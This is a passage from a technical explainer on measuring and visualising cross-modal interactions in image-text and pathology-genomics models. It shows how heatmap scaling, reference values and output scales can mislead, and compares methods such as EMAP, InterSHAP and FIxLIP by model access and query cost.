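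Finally, a user looking at one map needs to know whether the case is typical. In the plain network of Swift and colleagues, InterSHAP averaged 4.82%, with a standard deviation of 4.65 points that they attribute mainly to differences between patients. Since InterSHAP can't be negative, a few patients must have scores well above average. An interface could plot all patients' scores and mark the score of the patient on display. Attention wouldn't be a good basis for this plot, because the correlation between attention and InterSHAP was only 0.12 in the cross-attention model.

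### Equal totals, different maps

Suppose two classifiers see the caption "you smell wonderful" with a photograph of a skunk. The photograph has a website's logo in one corner. These are the only pair scores that aren't zero:

| | "smell" with the skunk | "smell" with the logo | Total interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Classifier B | 1 | 3 | 4 |

If every skunk photograph in the test set has this logo and no other photograph does, the two classifiers give matching outputs for every combination of caption and photograph. EMAP compares only whole captions and photographs, so it gives identical results for both classifiers. InterSHAP also gives identical results when it replaces a missing modality with examples from the data.

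A map of word-patch pairs immediately shows the difference between classifiers A and B. It also helps users predict what will happen if someone crops the logo out of the photograph. Classifier A will still give the insult 3 points, but classifier B will give it only 1 and miss it if the cut-off is 2.

### A tiny interaction in full colour

Many heatmaps give the highest score in each image the strongest colour. Suppose a model gives the same logit, 3, to two photographs with the same caption. The word "smell" has these scores with three patches:

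| Patch | First photograph | Second photograph | Colour strength in both, scaled separately | Second photograph on the first one's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 2.0 | 0.02 | 100% | 1% |
| Tail | 0.5 | 0.005 | 25% | 0.25% |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The separately scaled maps look identical, but removing the interactions lowers the first photograph's logit from 3 to 0.5 and its probability from 95% to 62%. For the second photograph, the logit falls only to 2.975 and the probability from 95.3% to 95.1%.

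A shared colour scale prevents this confusion but makes weak interactions hard to see. If users need to see the pattern of a weak interaction, the tool can keep separate scales and print the highest score and the total output beside each map.

### Striking maps and no loss of accuracy

Hessel and Lee found that removing interactions hardly affected accuracy on most ordinary classification tasks. A user could get this result from EMAP and still see maps that appear to show strong interactions in the same model. The colour scaling may make small interactions look large, or the interactions may be large but have no effect on accuracy.

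An interaction may strengthen an answer the model would have given anyway, as it does for the insult in the first skunk classifier when the cut-off is 2. If interactions correct 30 answers out of 1,000 and spoil another 30, accuracy stays the same even though 60 answers depend on them. Counting how many predictions EMAP changes would reveal this dependence.

The choice of examples also matters, because researchers tend to illustrate papers with clear cases. If only two answers in a test set of 500 depend on interactions, removing the interactions lowers accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, but all the paper's pictures could come from those two cases.

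The map and EMAP may also use different references, so the same insult can have an interaction of 4 on a map and 1 in EMAP. Only the EMAP value measures what EMAP removes.

### Weaknesses that maps and measures share

Changing the reference, the value that replaces masked inputs, can change a map as well as a numerical measure. Masking patches with zeros may exaggerate the interactions on a map, as zeros apparently did for InterSHAP in the glioma study. Repeating the calculation with a second reference would show which parts of the map depend on this choice.

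The output scale causes similar problems. Swift and colleagues give a hypothetical patient whose predicted log-risk is 0 with neither modality, 0.4 with the slide alone, 0.6 with the gene data alone, and 1.05 with both. The mixed difference is 0.05, about 5% of the total change. If we convert the log-risks to risks, the four outputs become 1, 1.49, 1.82 and 2.86. The mixed difference is now 0.54, or 29% of the total change, although the model is the same.

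These extra interactions can look convincing on a map. Suppose the log-risk is a sum of separate contributions from each patch and each gene. On the risk scale, every patch that contributes then interacts with every gene that contributes, and the strongest interactions are between the most important patches and genes. A doctor might take this pattern as evidence that the model has learned a biological relationship, when it comes entirely from the exponential function that converts log-risk to risk.

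### Access and cost

The table compares the main methods. "Scores" means a method needs only numerical outputs for inputs the user chooses. "Internals" means it needs the model's weights, gradients or hidden values.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | What it shows | What it can't answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMAP | Scores and correct labels | N² runs for N examples | Accuracy without interactions | Which units interact |
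| InterSHAP | Scores | At least four runs per example for two modalities | Interactions' share of the output | Whether interactions help accuracy |
| DIME | Scores | N² runs once, then N for each masked version of an input | Heatmaps of the additive and interaction parts | Which word a region interacts with |
| Second-order gradient | Internals | 2–3 seconds per word | Regions that interact with a chosen word | How much the interaction affects the answer |
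| Integrated Jacobians | Internals of a dual encoder | 50 steps per encoder | A score for each word-patch pair | What each unit contributes on its own |
| MultiSHAP | Scores | About 47,000 runs for 10 words and 49 patches | A score for each word-patch pair | What each unit contributes on its own |
| FIxLIP | Scores; internals for its usual text masking | About 2,900 encodings for a dual encoder | Separate effects and scores for all pairs | Which groups of three or more units interact |
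| Attention maps | Internals | One run | How much each word draws on each patch | Whether the answer depends on it |
| Relevance propagation | Internals | One run and one backward pass | One relevance score per unit | Whether the units interact |
| MultiViz feature pages | Internals and a data set | Over 72 hours to fit the simplified last layer for LXMERT on VQA | Examples that activate a feature | Whether the feature needs both modalities |

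Some models are available only through an interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs. EMAP, InterSHAP, DIME and MultiSHAP can work with such models if the interface returns a numerical score for the answer being explained. FIxLIP can too, if the user replaces or deletes words instead of hiding them from the model's attention. The other methods in the table can't work with these models.

The number of requests may still make a method impractical. EMAP needs 250,000 requests for 500 examples, while InterSHAP needs as few as 2,000 if it uses one replacement per missing modality. FIxLIP needs one request per encoding if the interface returns the image and text vectors, because the user can then compute the similarities. If the interface returns only a similarity for each pair, the same explanation takes about two million requests.

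An interface that returns only a written answer makes all of these methods much harder to use. The user can ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears, as long as the service varies its responses at random. With 100 responses for each of the four combinations in a mixed difference, the standard error can be as high as 0.1 on the probability scale, so only a large interaction, of about 0.2 or more, would be distinguishable from chance. Collecting that many responses is feasible for one question and one edited photograph, but not for a map with thousands of pairs.
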